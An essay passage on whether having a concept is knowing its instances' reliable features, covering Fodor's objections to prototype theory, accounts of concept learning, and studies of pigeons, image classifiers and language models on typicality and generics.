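On the simplest account of how people combine concepts, a purple apple is like any other apple except in colour. Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) thought that all prototype theories depend on this assumption, and tested it in *Why stereotypes don’t even make good defaults*. They asked people how likely sentences were to be true. Some people read that penguins live in cold climates, while others read the same sentence about flightless penguins (a typical modifier), solitary penguins (an atypical one) or solitary migrant penguins (two atypical ones).

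All three kinds of modifier lowered the ratings. If people had carried over everything else they believed about penguins, they should have rated the sentences alike, because being solitary has no obvious connection with climate. Connolly and colleagues concluded that people don't assume that a combination inherits the typical features of its parts. They also argued that assuming this would be a bad strategy, because each added modifier takes us further from the typical case. On their account, LITHUANIAN HAIR has only LITHUANIAN and HAIR as parts, and beliefs about what Lithuanian hair is like come later, from general knowledge.

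Jönsson and Hampton reply that the experiment exaggerates the effect because different people rated the different versions. They used the same sentences but showed each person both versions, and asked which was more likely to be true or whether they were equally likely. People chose "equally likely" 69% of the time for typical modifiers, 61% for one atypical modifier and 60% for two. When people preferred the plain sentence, they usually said either that it was odd to mention that the penguins were flightless, or that they knew something relevant, for instance that unripe peaches are less juicy. Such reasons made up 97% of the meaningful explanations for typical modifiers and 77% for atypical ones. Jönsson and Hampton calculate that a modifier lowered someone's confidence without such a reason in fewer than one case in ten.

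They also found that the more likely people thought a feature was for the plain noun, the more likely they tended to think it was for the noun with one or two atypical modifiers (correlations of 0.41 and 0.45). They argue that prototype theories do predict a change when a modifier is added. In selective modification, giving colour more weight leaves less for everything else, which is why the weight of being round fell from 0.35 to 0.28 in the purple apple example. Hampton's averaging has a similar effect. They admit that this argument assumes a feature's weight corresponds to how likely people think the feature is.

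Carrying features over is a reasonable strategy when the modifier has nothing to do with the feature. Suppose 900 of 1,000 penguins live in cold climates. For a group chosen at random, the best estimate is still 90%, but it is less certain for a small group. Among 500 penguins the true figure will rarely be more than two percentage points away, but among ten it could easily be 80% or 100%. This would justify more caution about solitary migrant penguins than about flightless ones, although Jönsson and Hampton doubt that people reason this way. The strategy fails badly only when the modifier does affect the feature, as "pet" does for living in a bowl.

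Jönsson and Hampton found a logical error in how people judge such claims. When people considered one claim more likely than the other, they tended to favor "all strawberries have seeds" over "all Lithuanian strawberries have seeds". The first claim can't be more likely, because it includes Lithuanian strawberries. We would expect this error if people judge by resemblance to a typical strawberry, but it is hard to explain if they first combine the concepts "Lithuanian" and "strawberry" logically and then consult what they know.

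Evidence is mixed on which features of a combined concept come to mind first. In one study, people were faster to confirm that boiled celery is soft (an emergent feature) than that it is green (a feature inherited from celery), which suggests that they don't begin with the prototype of celery. But in a later study, where people had to answer at fixed moments, inherited features became available before emergent ones. The first result may have occurred because boiling is relevant to softness but not to colour.

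On balance, the experiments favour Jönsson and Hampton's account of how people guess what a combination is like. They don't settle Fodor's objection, because a person can think of a combination without making such a guess. For example, someone who declines to say whether Lithuanian strawberries have seeds is still thinking about them.

### How much has to come from the parts?

Hampton and Jönsson accept that prototypes don't combine in the way Fodor requires, but reject his first premise. On their view, the content of a complex concept depends on its parts, how they are combined, and general knowledge. They argue that this is enough to explain productivity and systematicity. The six steps can be repeated, so people can form concepts of games that are also sports, hobbies and dangerous activities. Anyone who can apply the steps to sports that are also games can also apply them to games that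 are also sports.

Prinz holds a similar view. Rice (2013), in *Concept Empiricism, Content, and Compositionality*, explains that Prinz divides the process of combining concepts into three stages. Asked to think about pet fish, a person first searches her memory for an existing representation. If she finds none, she combines her usual representations of pets and of fish, either by replacing features or by pooling them. Then she uses what she knows to fill gaps and remove inconsistencies, as when she infers that a dog kept in an apartment should be quiet. She falls back on purely compositional thinking only when she has no relevant knowledge. Prinz therefore requires that people be able to build concepts from their parts alone, but not that they usually do so.

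This explains very well how people come to expect goldfish bowls, but is less satisfactory as an account of what they are thinking about. If general knowledge becomes part of PET FISH, an aquarium owner and a child who share the concepts PET and FISH will have different concepts of pet fish, and could then hardly disagree about what pet fish need. Del Pinal adds that understanding a phrase becomes much harder if any belief can affect the result.

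Rice raises a further requirement, reverse compositionality, that anyone who has a complex concept also has its parts. Without it, someone might think that Mary ate the fish but not have FISH available for the thought that the fish ate Mary. Prinz's first stage might violate the requirement, if a person could retrieve a ready-made image of a pet fish without having the concept PET. Rice thinks most complex concepts must meet the requirement but allows exceptions. The philosopher Philip Robbins rejects it entirely because he thinks it explains nothing that ordinary compositionality doesn't. He has a point about concepts that people build from their parts, since they must have had the parts to build them, but it doesn't apply to concepts that they retrieve whole.

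Del Pinal keeps Fodor's first premise and denies the fourth, that prototypes don't combine compositionally. He sets two conditions for compositionality. Every feature in a combination's prototype must come from the prototype of one of its parts, and the same combination rules must apply to all phrases of the same grammatical type. To meet these conditions, he lets prototypes include much more than statistics, including what things are for and where they come from. He also lets context affect which of this information a person selects for each word, but once she has selected it, her other beliefs can't affect how she combines it.

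On this account, the idea that an arctic bicycle has spiked tyres would have to come from what people already associate with "arctic" and "bicycle", perhaps that the Arctic is icy and that tyres grip the ground. Those facts make spikes a sensible idea, but people's concepts of the Arctic and of a bicycle need not include spikes. The step from ice to spikes looks like ordinary reasoning about what would be useful.

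A more serious problem with rescuing the statistical view this way is that the combined prototype may not be knowledge. Someone could have the same information about pets and fish in both of the worlds with the bowls. If she selects the same information in both and combines it by the same rules, she will form the same prototype of a pet fish, and in at least one world it will be wrong about where pet fish live. So a prototype derived entirely from the parts isn't guaranteed to match the facts about the whole. This is incompatible with the statistical view as Fodor states it, but Del Pinal can accept it because he doesn't think prototypes have to record what is statistically typical, and he regards them as only one component of a concept.

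### Prototypes for simple concepts only

Laurence and Margolis think Fodor's argument fails even if prototypes never combine. They first reject Fodor's second premise, that a concept has to be nothing but its prototype. If a concept also has a core that determines what the concept applies to, only the cores have to combine. But as we saw with odd numbers, dividing concepts this way gives up most of the statistical view.

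Their other reply is to deny the third premise, that complex concepts must get their content in the same way as simple ones. They point out that Fodor's own theory doesn't meet this requirement. He thinks DOG refers to dogs because of a law that connects dogs with the symbol. But he doesn't think a further law connects dog owners with DOG OWNER. That concept applies to dog owners because of what its parts refer to and how they are arranged.

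A prototype theorist can say the same. Suppose a concept applies to whatever is similar enough to its prototype. PET FISH can then apply to whatever passes the tests for both PET and FISH, and NOT A CAT to whatever fails the test for CAT. Neither combination needs a prototype of its own. In both of the imaginary worlds, PET FISH would apply to the same 50 animals, wherever they lived. A goldfish could be a typical pet fish because people have seen a lot of pet fish, not because of the concept's content.

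This is the most convincing answer to Fodor, and it fits the way many prototype theorists already describe their theory, as an account of concepts expressed by single words. It assumes that a goldfish is similar enough to a typical pet to pass the first test. If it weren't, the prototype for PET would misclassify goldfish even before PET was combined with another concept, just as a prototype may misclassify painted ducks or plucked penguins. Prototype theorists would have to deal with these problems for simple concepts anyway.

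If PET FISH gets its content from its parts, a person can have the concept without knowing any feature that pet fish reliably have, beyond those that follow from being a pet and a fish. So having a concept isn't, in general, the same as knowing the reliable features of its instances. Someone who still holds that the two are the same for PET and FISH has to explain why a person can think about pet fish without knowing what they are usually like, but couldn't think about fish in the same way.

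## Can the beliefs come before the concept?

Knowing some of the things fish are usually like, for instance that they live in water, seems to presuppose the concept FISH. This is a problem for explaining what having FISH consists in by saying that nobody can think about fish without such knowledge. To know that fish live in water, a person has to believe it, and that belief is a thought about fish. If concepts are parts of thoughts, FISH is part of that belief, so only someone who has FISH can hold it. The same goes for BIRD and the belief that birds fly.

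The objection is that having the concept BIRD can't consist in believing that birds fly, even if everyone who has the concept believes this. Such beliefs contain BIRD, so saying that a person lacks them doesn't explain what she lacks when she lacks the concept.

She could avoid the circularity by thinking of birds in some other way, say as the animals that wake her at dawn, and learning that those animals have feathers and fly. But the grandson who has never come across a dog could likewise learn that Granny's favourite animals bark, and he might go on thinking of them only as Granny's favourites.

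In *Having Concepts*, Fodor quotes Peacocke's rule that, to avoid circularity, an account of what it takes to have a concept mustn't rely on that concept when it describes the thinker's state of mind. Fodor argues that belief-based accounts are circular in this way whether they appeal to sorting or to inference.

### Sorting dogs by their bark

Suppose dogs bark and nothing else does. A girl who had never thought of dogs as dogs could still separate them from all other animals by listening. She would need the concept BARKER, but not DOG. We could find out which concept she was using by asking how she would classify a dog that could no longer bark.

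Sometimes there is no such test. Any closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles, so a child who counts corners and a child who counts sides will agree about every possible figure, although the first is using TRIANGLE and the second TRILATERAL. Fodor concludes that sorting shows a child has TRIANGLE only if she sorts the figures as triangles, which she can't do without having TRIANGLE.

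He finds the same circle in the idea that having the concept PAIN means being able to tell from people's behaviour when they are in pain. A nurse who relied on grimaces and groans might have only a concept of grimacing and groaning. If she took the groans to be signs of pain, she would already have the concept PAIN.

One could answer that the two children differ in more than their judgments. If we covered the corners of a figure, the first child would hesitate and the second would carry on counting. We can describe this difference without saying that either child thinks of triangles as triangles, though we have to suppose that one responds to corners and the other to sides. The explanation is then no longer circular, because TRIANGLE depends on CORNER and CORNER on something simpler. A statistical theorist may accept this, since she already explains BIRD in terms of feathers and flight. But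 she still has to explain why a girl who sorts by barking, fur and wagging tails has the concept DOG, and not just a concept like BARKER with more features.

### Why "and" is compelling

Peacocke's condition for having the concept of conjunction is that a thinker finds certain inferences compelling because of their form. The condition doesn't mention conjunction. Fodor asks what "because of their form" means. If the form only has to cause her to accept the inferences, a reflex would be enough. So would a disease that made people accept "p and q" exactly when they accept both p and q, which Fodor calls "conjunctivitis". The form must therefore be her reason for accepting the inferences.

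But the form of a sentence can be either its logical form or just the arrangement of its words. The logical form of "John swims and Mary swims" is "p and q", and she needs the concept AND to recognise it. The arrangement of the words isn't enough to justify inferring that John swims, because "John swims or Mary swims" has the same arrangement and doesn't imply it. So she must be relying on what "and" means.

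Fodor accepts such rules as a way of stating what "and" means. We can say that "p and q" is true if and only if p is true and q is true, even though this statement uses "and", because our audience already understands the word. Someone who lacked the concept couldn't learn it from that sentence.

I think Peacocke can resist this argument. If a person had to judge an inference valid before she could draw it, she would need a further inference to get from that judgement to the conclusion, and so on without end. At some point she must simply move from one thought to another without first judging the step valid. A settled habit of doing so with any two thoughts, in combination with everything else she thinks, is quite unlike a reflex. However, this defence relies on a habit of inferring, not a belief, so it doesn't support the claim that having BIRD consists in knowing things about birds.

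### Getting two concepts at once

Perhaps neither the belief nor the concept has to come first. Fodor quotes Davidson's remark that thought requires a perceiver, something perceived and an interpreter, and that none of these is prior to the others. One could say the same of a concept and the beliefs that go with it. Someone might acquire them together, just as a man becomes a husband and gains a spouse at the same time.

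This removes the worry about timing. But we understand how a wedding makes a couple married because we can describe the ceremony without assuming that they already are. A theorist who wants to say what it is to have the concept BIRD likewise needs to describe what gives someone the concept without assuming that they already have it.

The philosophers Frank Ramsey and David Lewis worked out a method that might supply it. Ramsey showed how to restate a theory without its new terms, and Lewis used the result to define those terms together. Here is a toy theory of an island's wildlife, in which the new terms are "bird" and "nest":

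1. Birds build nests and lay their eggs in them.
2. Nests consist of twigs.
3. Every animal with feathers is a bird.

The theory describes birds partly by their nests and nests partly by the birds that build them. Ramsey's step is to replace the new terms with variables and say that something fits:

There are kinds x and y such that x's build y's and lay their eggs in them, y's are made of twigs, and every animal with feathers is an x.

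Lewis lets "bird" and "nest" refer to the pair of kinds that fits, provided that only one pair does. Suppose the only animals on the island are crows, sparrows, squirrels and turtles, and the turtles dig their own nesting holes.

| x | y | x's build y's and lay eggs in them | y's consist of twigs | Every feathered animal is an x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrels | Squirrels' nests | no | yes | no |
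| Turtles | Holes in the sand | yes | no | no |
| Crows | Crows' nests | yes | yes | no |
| Crows and sparrows | Their nests | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last pair fits, though without the third sentence the crows would fit too. To believe the sentence with the variables, a person needs concepts such as EGG, TWIG and FEATHER, but not BIRD or NEST. She can then acquire those two concepts by introducing a symbol for each of the two kinds that fit.

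This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, but it has problems. If one crow builds its nest from wire, no pair fits exactly. Lewis allowed for this by accepting a near enough fit, but someone whose theory is badly wrong would still have no concept, or the wrong one. People with different theories would also have different definitions, so it would again be unclear how they could share a concept.

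The method also can't work for every concept at once. If we replaced EGG, TWIG, FEATHER and every other concept with variables, the sentence would mean only that some things are related in a certain pattern. Almost any large enough collection of things would fit that pattern, just as distances of 3, 4 and 5 could separate three towns or three birds. As with prototypes, the most basic concepts must get their content in another way.

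### Features without beliefs

Something simpler than a belief might also come before the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes how a child could form a stereotype of trees by seeing many of them. Her mind averages what she sees and gives more weight to features she meets more often. She doesn't ever need to think that trees have leaves. Similarly, she might come to expect flight when she sees feathers and a beak. These links are between features and don't include the concept BIRD, so there is no circle.

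A theorist who appeals to associations between features instead of beliefs has given up the belief-based claim. Salt makes many people think of pepper, but they don't thereby believe anything about salt. An association isn't true or false, so it can't be knowledge, which the statistical view requires as Fodor states it. An expectation can at least turn out wrong, but it still falls short of a belief. Someone who believes that birds fly can also wonder whether that is true, or decide that penguins are an exception, and a mere link between features doesn't enable her to do either.

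She could still keep the other half of the view by treating concepts as abilities, but she would again have to explain how being able to respond to a dog's reliable features differs from having a long version of BARKER.

### Testing a hypothesis about birds

A child who doesn't yet have BIRD has to get it somehow. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that she can't learn it. Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

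1. To learn BIRD is to frame and confirm a hypothesis that something is a bird if and only if it is F.
2. To frame the hypothesis, the child must be able to think of things as F.
3. If BIRD consists of simpler concepts, she can use those to think of F. If it doesn't, she needs BIRD itself.
4. Since nobody can find definitions for most everyday concepts, most of them probably don't consist of simpler ones.
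5. So people don't learn most of their concepts.

Fodor inferred that nearly all the concepts we express with single words are innate. Few people agreed. By 2005 he had decided that the argument didn't need the fourth step. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), a symposium transcript, records his revised version. Suppose BACHELOR is the concept of an unmarried man. To test the hypothesis that it is, someone has to be able to think about unmarried men, which means she already has BACHELOR. Fodor concluded that nobody can learn any concept, whether or not it has a definition.

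Fodor added that a concept could be neither learned nor innate. Some animals, for example, acquire things from experience by imprinting, which doesn't involve testing hypotheses.

In *LOT 2*, a review of Fodor's 2008 book of the same name, Wilson finds this old complaint in the nineteenth-century logician Christoph Sigwart, who compared forming a concept by abstraction to using one's spectacles to look for those same spectacles. Wilson thinks computing suggests a way round it. Programmers often take a routine written for the flight of cannonballs and use it to work out how far a rope sags. The symbols keep their mathematical role but no longer stand for anything about cannonballs. If brains reuse old routines in this way, a person could come to think about something new without first describing it in her old concepts.

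### The stereotype as a stage

In the 2008 book, Fodor proposed that people acquire a concept in two stages. Margolis and Laurence (2011) explain in *Learning Matters* that a child first learns a stereotype, a statistical summary of her experience. A process in the brain then takes her from the stereotype to the concept. In a passage Wilson quotes, Fodor writes that after the stereotype "neurology takes over". He insists that the second stage involves no reasoning or even computation, and that psychology can't explain it.

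So the chief critic of the statistical view came to think that something very like knowledge of reliable features normally precedes a concept. He still denied that having the concept is the same as having that knowledge. A child could acquire the concept BIRD by first forming a summary of birds' typical features, such as feathers and flight, but the summary needn't be part of the concept.

Margolis and Laurence object that Fodor can't consistently say that people learn stereotypes. If all learning is hypothesis testing, a child would need the stereotype before she could test whether it was right. If she can learn a stereotype in some other way, perhaps she can learn a concept that way too.

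Cain takes the second option for prototypes. A child's prototype of a dog grows as experience adds features and adjusts their weights, and she never puts it forward as a hypothesis. This seems right, and it means Fodor was wrong to equate learning with testing hypotheses. But it doesn't yet explain how anyone learns a concept that has no parts, because adding features only produces a longer list of them.

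The second stage also has problems. Margolis and Laurence point out that many people have much the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, but can acquire either concept without the other. People in different cultures agree closely on the best examples of colours but draw the boundaries between them in different places, and children learn their own community's boundaries. If the brain simply turned a stereotype into a concept, children everywhere should end up with the same colour concepts. Nor can people get the concept PURGATORY by summarising instances they have seen, because they haven't seen any.

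### A new symbol for zebras

Margolis and Laurence think children can learn even concepts without parts, in much the way Margolis described for CAT. When a child first sees zebras, her mind sets up a new symbol and stores their shape and stripes with it. This information, along with her assumption that zebras share some hidden property, ties the symbol to zebras, so it comes to mean zebra. *The Origins of Concepts* (Weiskopf, 2008) similarly describes learning a concept as coming to use a new representation of a property, through processes that are sensitive to evidence.

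On this account, there is no circle. The information about stripes comes before the concept, but it isn't yet a belief about zebras as such, because the symbol doesn't yet mean zebra. The information becomes such a belief when the symbol gets its meaning.

Fodor replied that the child may learn the information, but she acquires the concept without learning it. The information needn't be true, since the ancient Greeks thought that stars were holes in the heavens, and this theory enabled them to think about stars. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few lucky cases don't show that nobody ever learns a concept, any more than penguins show that birds can't fly. The child with the zebras isn't lucky, because the function of her mind is to gather such information, and it does so reliably. The stars example is a problem for the statistical view in any case, because the Greeks got the concept STAR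 with the help of a belief that was false of every star.

Cain accepts that children could learn concepts in this way, but doubts that they do. Different kinds have different sorts of hidden property. A liquid is water because of its chemical structure, but milk has to come from an animal that feeds its young with it. If reptiles on a planet without mammals made a liquid in a laboratory, it wouldn't be milk, even if it matched cow's milk molecule for molecule. A child who assumes only that milk has some hidden property hasn't settled which sort it is, and parents rarely tell her. Cain concludes that children couldn't reliably learn the same concepts as the adults around them. But the child may not have to settle the question herself. If Putnam could leave it to botanists to distinguish elms from beeches, the child can presumably leave it to others to decide what counts as milk.

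Cain is more persuasive about complex concepts. Margolis and Laurence describe a dancer who watches a Scottish country dance with eight moves until she has worked out all but one. She then spots the missing move and puts the sequence together. She finishes all her testing before she has the complete concept, so she seems to have learned it without circularity. Cain replies that the dancer had the concept all along. Someone who has the concepts ANGRY and AARDVARK can already think of an angry aardvark, so seeing one on television doesn't give her a new concept. Likewise, the dancer could already think of those eight moves in that order, and she learned that this dance consists of them. If having a concept is being able to think thoughts that contain it, I think Cain is right.

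### Force, mass and acceleration

The psychologist Susan Carey's account of learning is closer to Ramsey and Lewis's. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, argues that children start with rich innate concepts but later acquire others that they couldn't have expressed before. One way they do this is "bootstrapping". Course notes from the University of Warwick quote her example of physics students, who learn how force, mass and acceleration are related before they can define any of them in terms they already understand. At first the words are only placeholders in sentences and equations, and they get their meanings later.

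A student can therefore repeat that force equals mass times acceleration without yet having a belief about force. The equation alone can't give its terms their meanings, because "voltage equals current times resistance" has the same form. The student also has to connect the words with things like pushing a loaded trolley, just as the island theory needed eggs and feathers.

According to Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, Carey thinks people make the connection by analogy, mapping the structure of the symbols onto the things they are learning about. Spelke uses children's concepts of whole numbers to cast doubt on this, and suggests that language may help them in other ways. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, agree with Carey that people can learn new basic concepts, but think bootstrapping is only one of several ways to do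 it.

### Babies and animals

Babies can't learn their first concepts by repeating equations, or by testing hypotheses if they have no concepts to frame them in. The psychologist Jean Mandler made the point about hypotheses at the 2005 symposium that Niyogi and Snedeker transcribed. Drawing on research with infants, she argued that a seven-month-old who looks at a dog thinks ANIMAL, and acquires the concept DOG many months later. This reverses the usual view that children begin with middle-level concepts such as DOG and CUP, although they may learn the words in a different order from the concepts.

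Mandler thinks that babies attend more to what things do than to what they look like. A baby's first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things from a distance. The baby builds this concept from a small innate stock of spatial notions, perhaps sixteen, such as paths, contact and containers. The baby redescribes what it sees in these simpler terms, without forming a hypothesis. Mandler doesn't count familiarity with how things look, on its own, as having a concept.

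If Mandler is right, something very like the statistical view is true of the baby's concept ANIMAL, since it is made up of features that animals reliably have. But the baby can't yet talk, so on Davidson's view she has no beliefs, and it would be odd to say she knows any generalisations about animals. Whatever she has must be simpler than the knowledge the statistical view requires.

Fodor said at the same event that nobody can sort things that she can't think about. A coin-sorting machine sorts coins without thinking about them, so he must mean sorting things as coins or as animals. It is hard to establish whether the baby sorts things as animals. Suppose she sees a clockwork mouse that starts moving by itself, runs around and turns whenever she claps. If she treats it as she treats animals, she may have the concept ANIMAL and be mistaken about the mouse, or she may have only a concept of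 things that move this way and be making no mistake. We could wait until she is older, open up the mouse and see whether she changes her mind, but by then she will have many beliefs about animals, and we won't be able to tell from her answer which concept she had at seven months.

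## What learned systems know about reliable features

If having the concept BIRD is the same as knowing which features birds reliably have, then anything that knows those features has the concept, whether it is a baby, a pigeon or a computer program. Programs are in some ways easier to study than babies, because researchers can ask a program the same question a thousand times, change one thing and ask again, and look at what happens inside it.

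*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, recommends testing AI systems with methods that psychologists developed to study animals, infants and people with brain damage. It also warns that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. If that is right, a good score on such tests may not mean the same thing for a program as for a child.

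### Pigeons and photographs

In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964), psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons with more than 1,200 colour slides. Pecking could bring food only when the slide showed a person. The people might be near or far, alone or in a crowd, dressed or naked, and partly hidden behind trees or cars, so no simple shape or patch of colour distinguished the slides with people. The pigeons still learned to peck much faster at those slides.

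Pigeons have excellent memories for pictures, and in 1984 William Vaughan and Sharon Greene taught some to sort 320 slides into two arbitrary groups. But memorising slides explains how pigeons sort new ones only if they compare each new slide with those they remember, as exemplar theory suggests.

The pigeons clearly learned something about what people reliably look like. They couldn't have learned that people talk or have hearts, so they knew only a few of the reliable features of people, and the statistical view includes no threshold for how many are enough. Like the girl who sorts dogs by their bark, they may also have lacked the relevant concept, having only a concept of a certain look rather than of people.

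### Patterns people can't see

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into categories. In the 2010s, researchers discovered that they could make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice, and this seemed like a malfunction.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took small photographs from ten categories, including dogs, cats and ships, and altered each one slightly until a classifier put it in a different, randomly chosen category. They then gave it that category's label. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled; a dog might be marked as a cat. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63% of the time, compared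 with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, they gave every picture in a given category the same wrong label, so everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier was still right 44% of the time.

The slight alterations were the new classifier's only source of accurate information about cats, so the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, where people don't notice them.

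Such pixel patterns are statistically reliable because they are more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. If the concept CAT included every such feature, nobody would have had the whole concept before image classifiers existed. A defender of the statistical view could reply that these are features of photographs rather than of cats, since a cat has whiskers whether or not anyone photographs it, but the pixel patterns exist only in images. That seems right, but it means that a classifier has learned about pictures of cats, and it needs some further connection with cats before we can say that it knows anything about them.

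The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are real regularities that people happen to miss, or artefacts of the way neural networks process pictures. Good predictions don't settle the question, because an artefact can be informative. For example, an ambulance's siren sounds higher as it approaches, and the pitch is good evidence of which way the ambulance is going even though the siren itself hasn't changed.

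Later results suggest that the patterns are partly artefacts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns are much less useful to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of pictures. If the patterns were simply part of what cats look like, these networks would probably benefit from them too. But Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues reported in the same year that such alterations can also influence people. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people picked the one altered in that direction slightly more often than chance.

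A feature can also be visible and reliable without being much use as part of a concept. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels, and 950 of the cows but only 50 of the camels are standing on grass. It could get 95% of these pictures right by looking only at the ground, but it would then call a cow on a beach a camel. People also know that cows usually stand on grass, but they can still recognise a cow on a beach. The classifier has learned a true generalisation, and its mistake is to use it as the test for whether an animal is a cow.

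### Concepts from descriptions

Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, so they learn about cats mainly from what people write about them, much of which describes what cats are like. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) compared how 21 models represented common words with how the same words were related in Wikidata, a large public database of facts. Within each family of models, larger models generally matched Wikidata better.

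Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, tested whether a model could work out a concept from a description. They showed Llama 3 70B, an open model, example descriptions paired with the matching words, then gave it a new description and had it supply the word. Given "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", it should produce "moon". It gave exactly the right word 80% of the time after one example and 89% after 24. Another 66 models showed similar trends, and larger ones generally did better.

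To check that the model wasn't just copying, Xu and colleagues gave it an example that paired the description it would have to name with a wrong label, such as a random word. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead.

They then compared people's judgements with the pattern of activity that each description produced in the model. For contrast, they ran the same tests with FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers.

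| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Putting objects in the right category, such as food or animals | 91% | 78% |
| Correlation with people's ratings of how similar two things are | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Choosing the same odd one out of three as a person did | 52% | 43% |

Chance accuracy on the last test is 33%, and the level of agreement between people limits the achievable accuracy to about 68%. For the first test, the researchers put each object in the category with the closest prototype. Comparing each object with individual category members worked about as well, so the result isn't evidence for prototypes over exemplars.

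The activity patterns also contained information about how much of a feature things have, for example that cheetahs are very fast for animals but not especially large. Xu and colleagues used the patterns to predict people's ratings on 52 such scales. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 of the 52 were above 0.5. The lowest correlation was for a scale that rated clothing by age, which probably meant the age of the typical wearer or something close to it.

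This is strong evidence that a system can learn many reliable features from text alone. The model's odd-one-out choices differed most from people's on colour and texture. But Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also learn about colour largely by inference, and we wouldn't say that they lack the concept BANANA.

It is less clear whether the model uses this information. The researchers extracted it with their own methods, and note that a model doesn't necessarily draw on these representations when it writes ordinary text. A system can contain information without knowing it, as a library contains the fact that cheetahs are fast.

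### Oak, hammer, rose

Knowing that birds fly is only part of what prototype theory describes. It also describes how people judge robins to be more typical than penguins and think of typical examples first.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for the same gradations inside more than 40 open models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic 1970s studies, including Rosch's and the one with the bookends. First they had a program group the items by how close together each model placed them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories, the groups scored about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Then they measured how close each item was to its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. Most of the correlations were below 0.2, though BERT, a much smaller and older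 model, reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure. The claim about internal structure depends heavily on one measure of typicality. A model could encode that robins sing and fly, and use this in its answers, without placing the word "robin" close to the word "bird". Xu and colleagues found much better agreement on graded features when they supplied a description and several examples. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they couldn't include the leading companies' closed models.

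One can instead ask a model for an example and see which it gives first. Parikh (2026) did this in *The One-Word Census* with 105 models, including GPT models from 3.5 to 6.1 and recent versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model gave one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" for 96 categories, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of all the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. Models answered "oak" just as often when the prompt didn't ask for one word.

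People's first answers vary much more. For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed members of a category some twenty years earlier:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, averaged over categories | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. This wasn't a matched experiment, because the students were listing as many examples as they could and Parikh used only the first. The comparison also pools repeated answers from each model. But each model could be counted just once in 14 of the categories, and there the models' top answer still made up 75% of their answers, compared with 34% for the students' top answer. The two groups had the same top answer in only five of those 14 categories.

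The models give certain examples far more often than others, but these aren't always the ones people think of first. Word frequency alone doesn't explain their answers either. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only four of 828 answers for a vegetable were "potato".

Much of the concentration seems to come from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to respond helpfully. Parikh tested an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages. When it had been trained only to predict text, 23% of its answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. After training on sample responses, 54% did. The earlier version already usually ranked that answer first among the main candidates, so the later training apparently made the model give its top-ranked answer more often. We shouldn't infer that a model knows less about willows just because it always says "oak".

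Word associations show a similar pattern. In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three open models the same word 100 times and recorded the first word each produced in reply. For "beach", 47% of people say "sand", and a hundred people give 30 different answers. At the standard randomness setting, Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model, said "sand" every time. The two smaller models gave more varied but less typical answers. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the largest model as behaving like a single "prototypical" participant.

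Averages over many people can agree almost perfectly even when the individuals don't, as we saw with typicality ratings. A model that has learned from millions of writers may therefore match the average better than most people do. This would make it a good source on what a population finds typical, but its prototype still needn't match any particular person's.

### Lions and their manes

People accept "lions have manes" but reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. As with Leslie's ducks, knowing how common a feature is isn't enough to predict whether people will accept general statements like these, called generics. Generics are therefore a harder test of what models have learned.

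Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to judge 84 generics that an earlier experiment had given to people, and 732 more from ordinary text. Each model also rated how common the property is in the kind and how well it sets the kind apart, which are roughly the category validity and cue validity of the invented bird example. In the earlier experiment, both ratings helped to predict whether people accepted generics that describe a feature:

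A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

Here A is how acceptable people find the generic, from −3 to 3. P is how common they think the property is, from 0 to 100, and C is how strongly they think it indicates the kind, from −3 to 3. The last term means that each matters less when the other is high. With some invented ratings, the formula gives:

| | Rare property (P = 10) | Common property (P = 90) |
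|---|---|---|
| Strong sign of the kind (C = 3) | 1.77 | 2.57 |
| Weak sign of the kind (C = −1) | −2.47 | 1.53 |

People accept a rare property if it is distinctive, as with mosquitoes that carry malaria. If it isn't distinctive, it has to be common.

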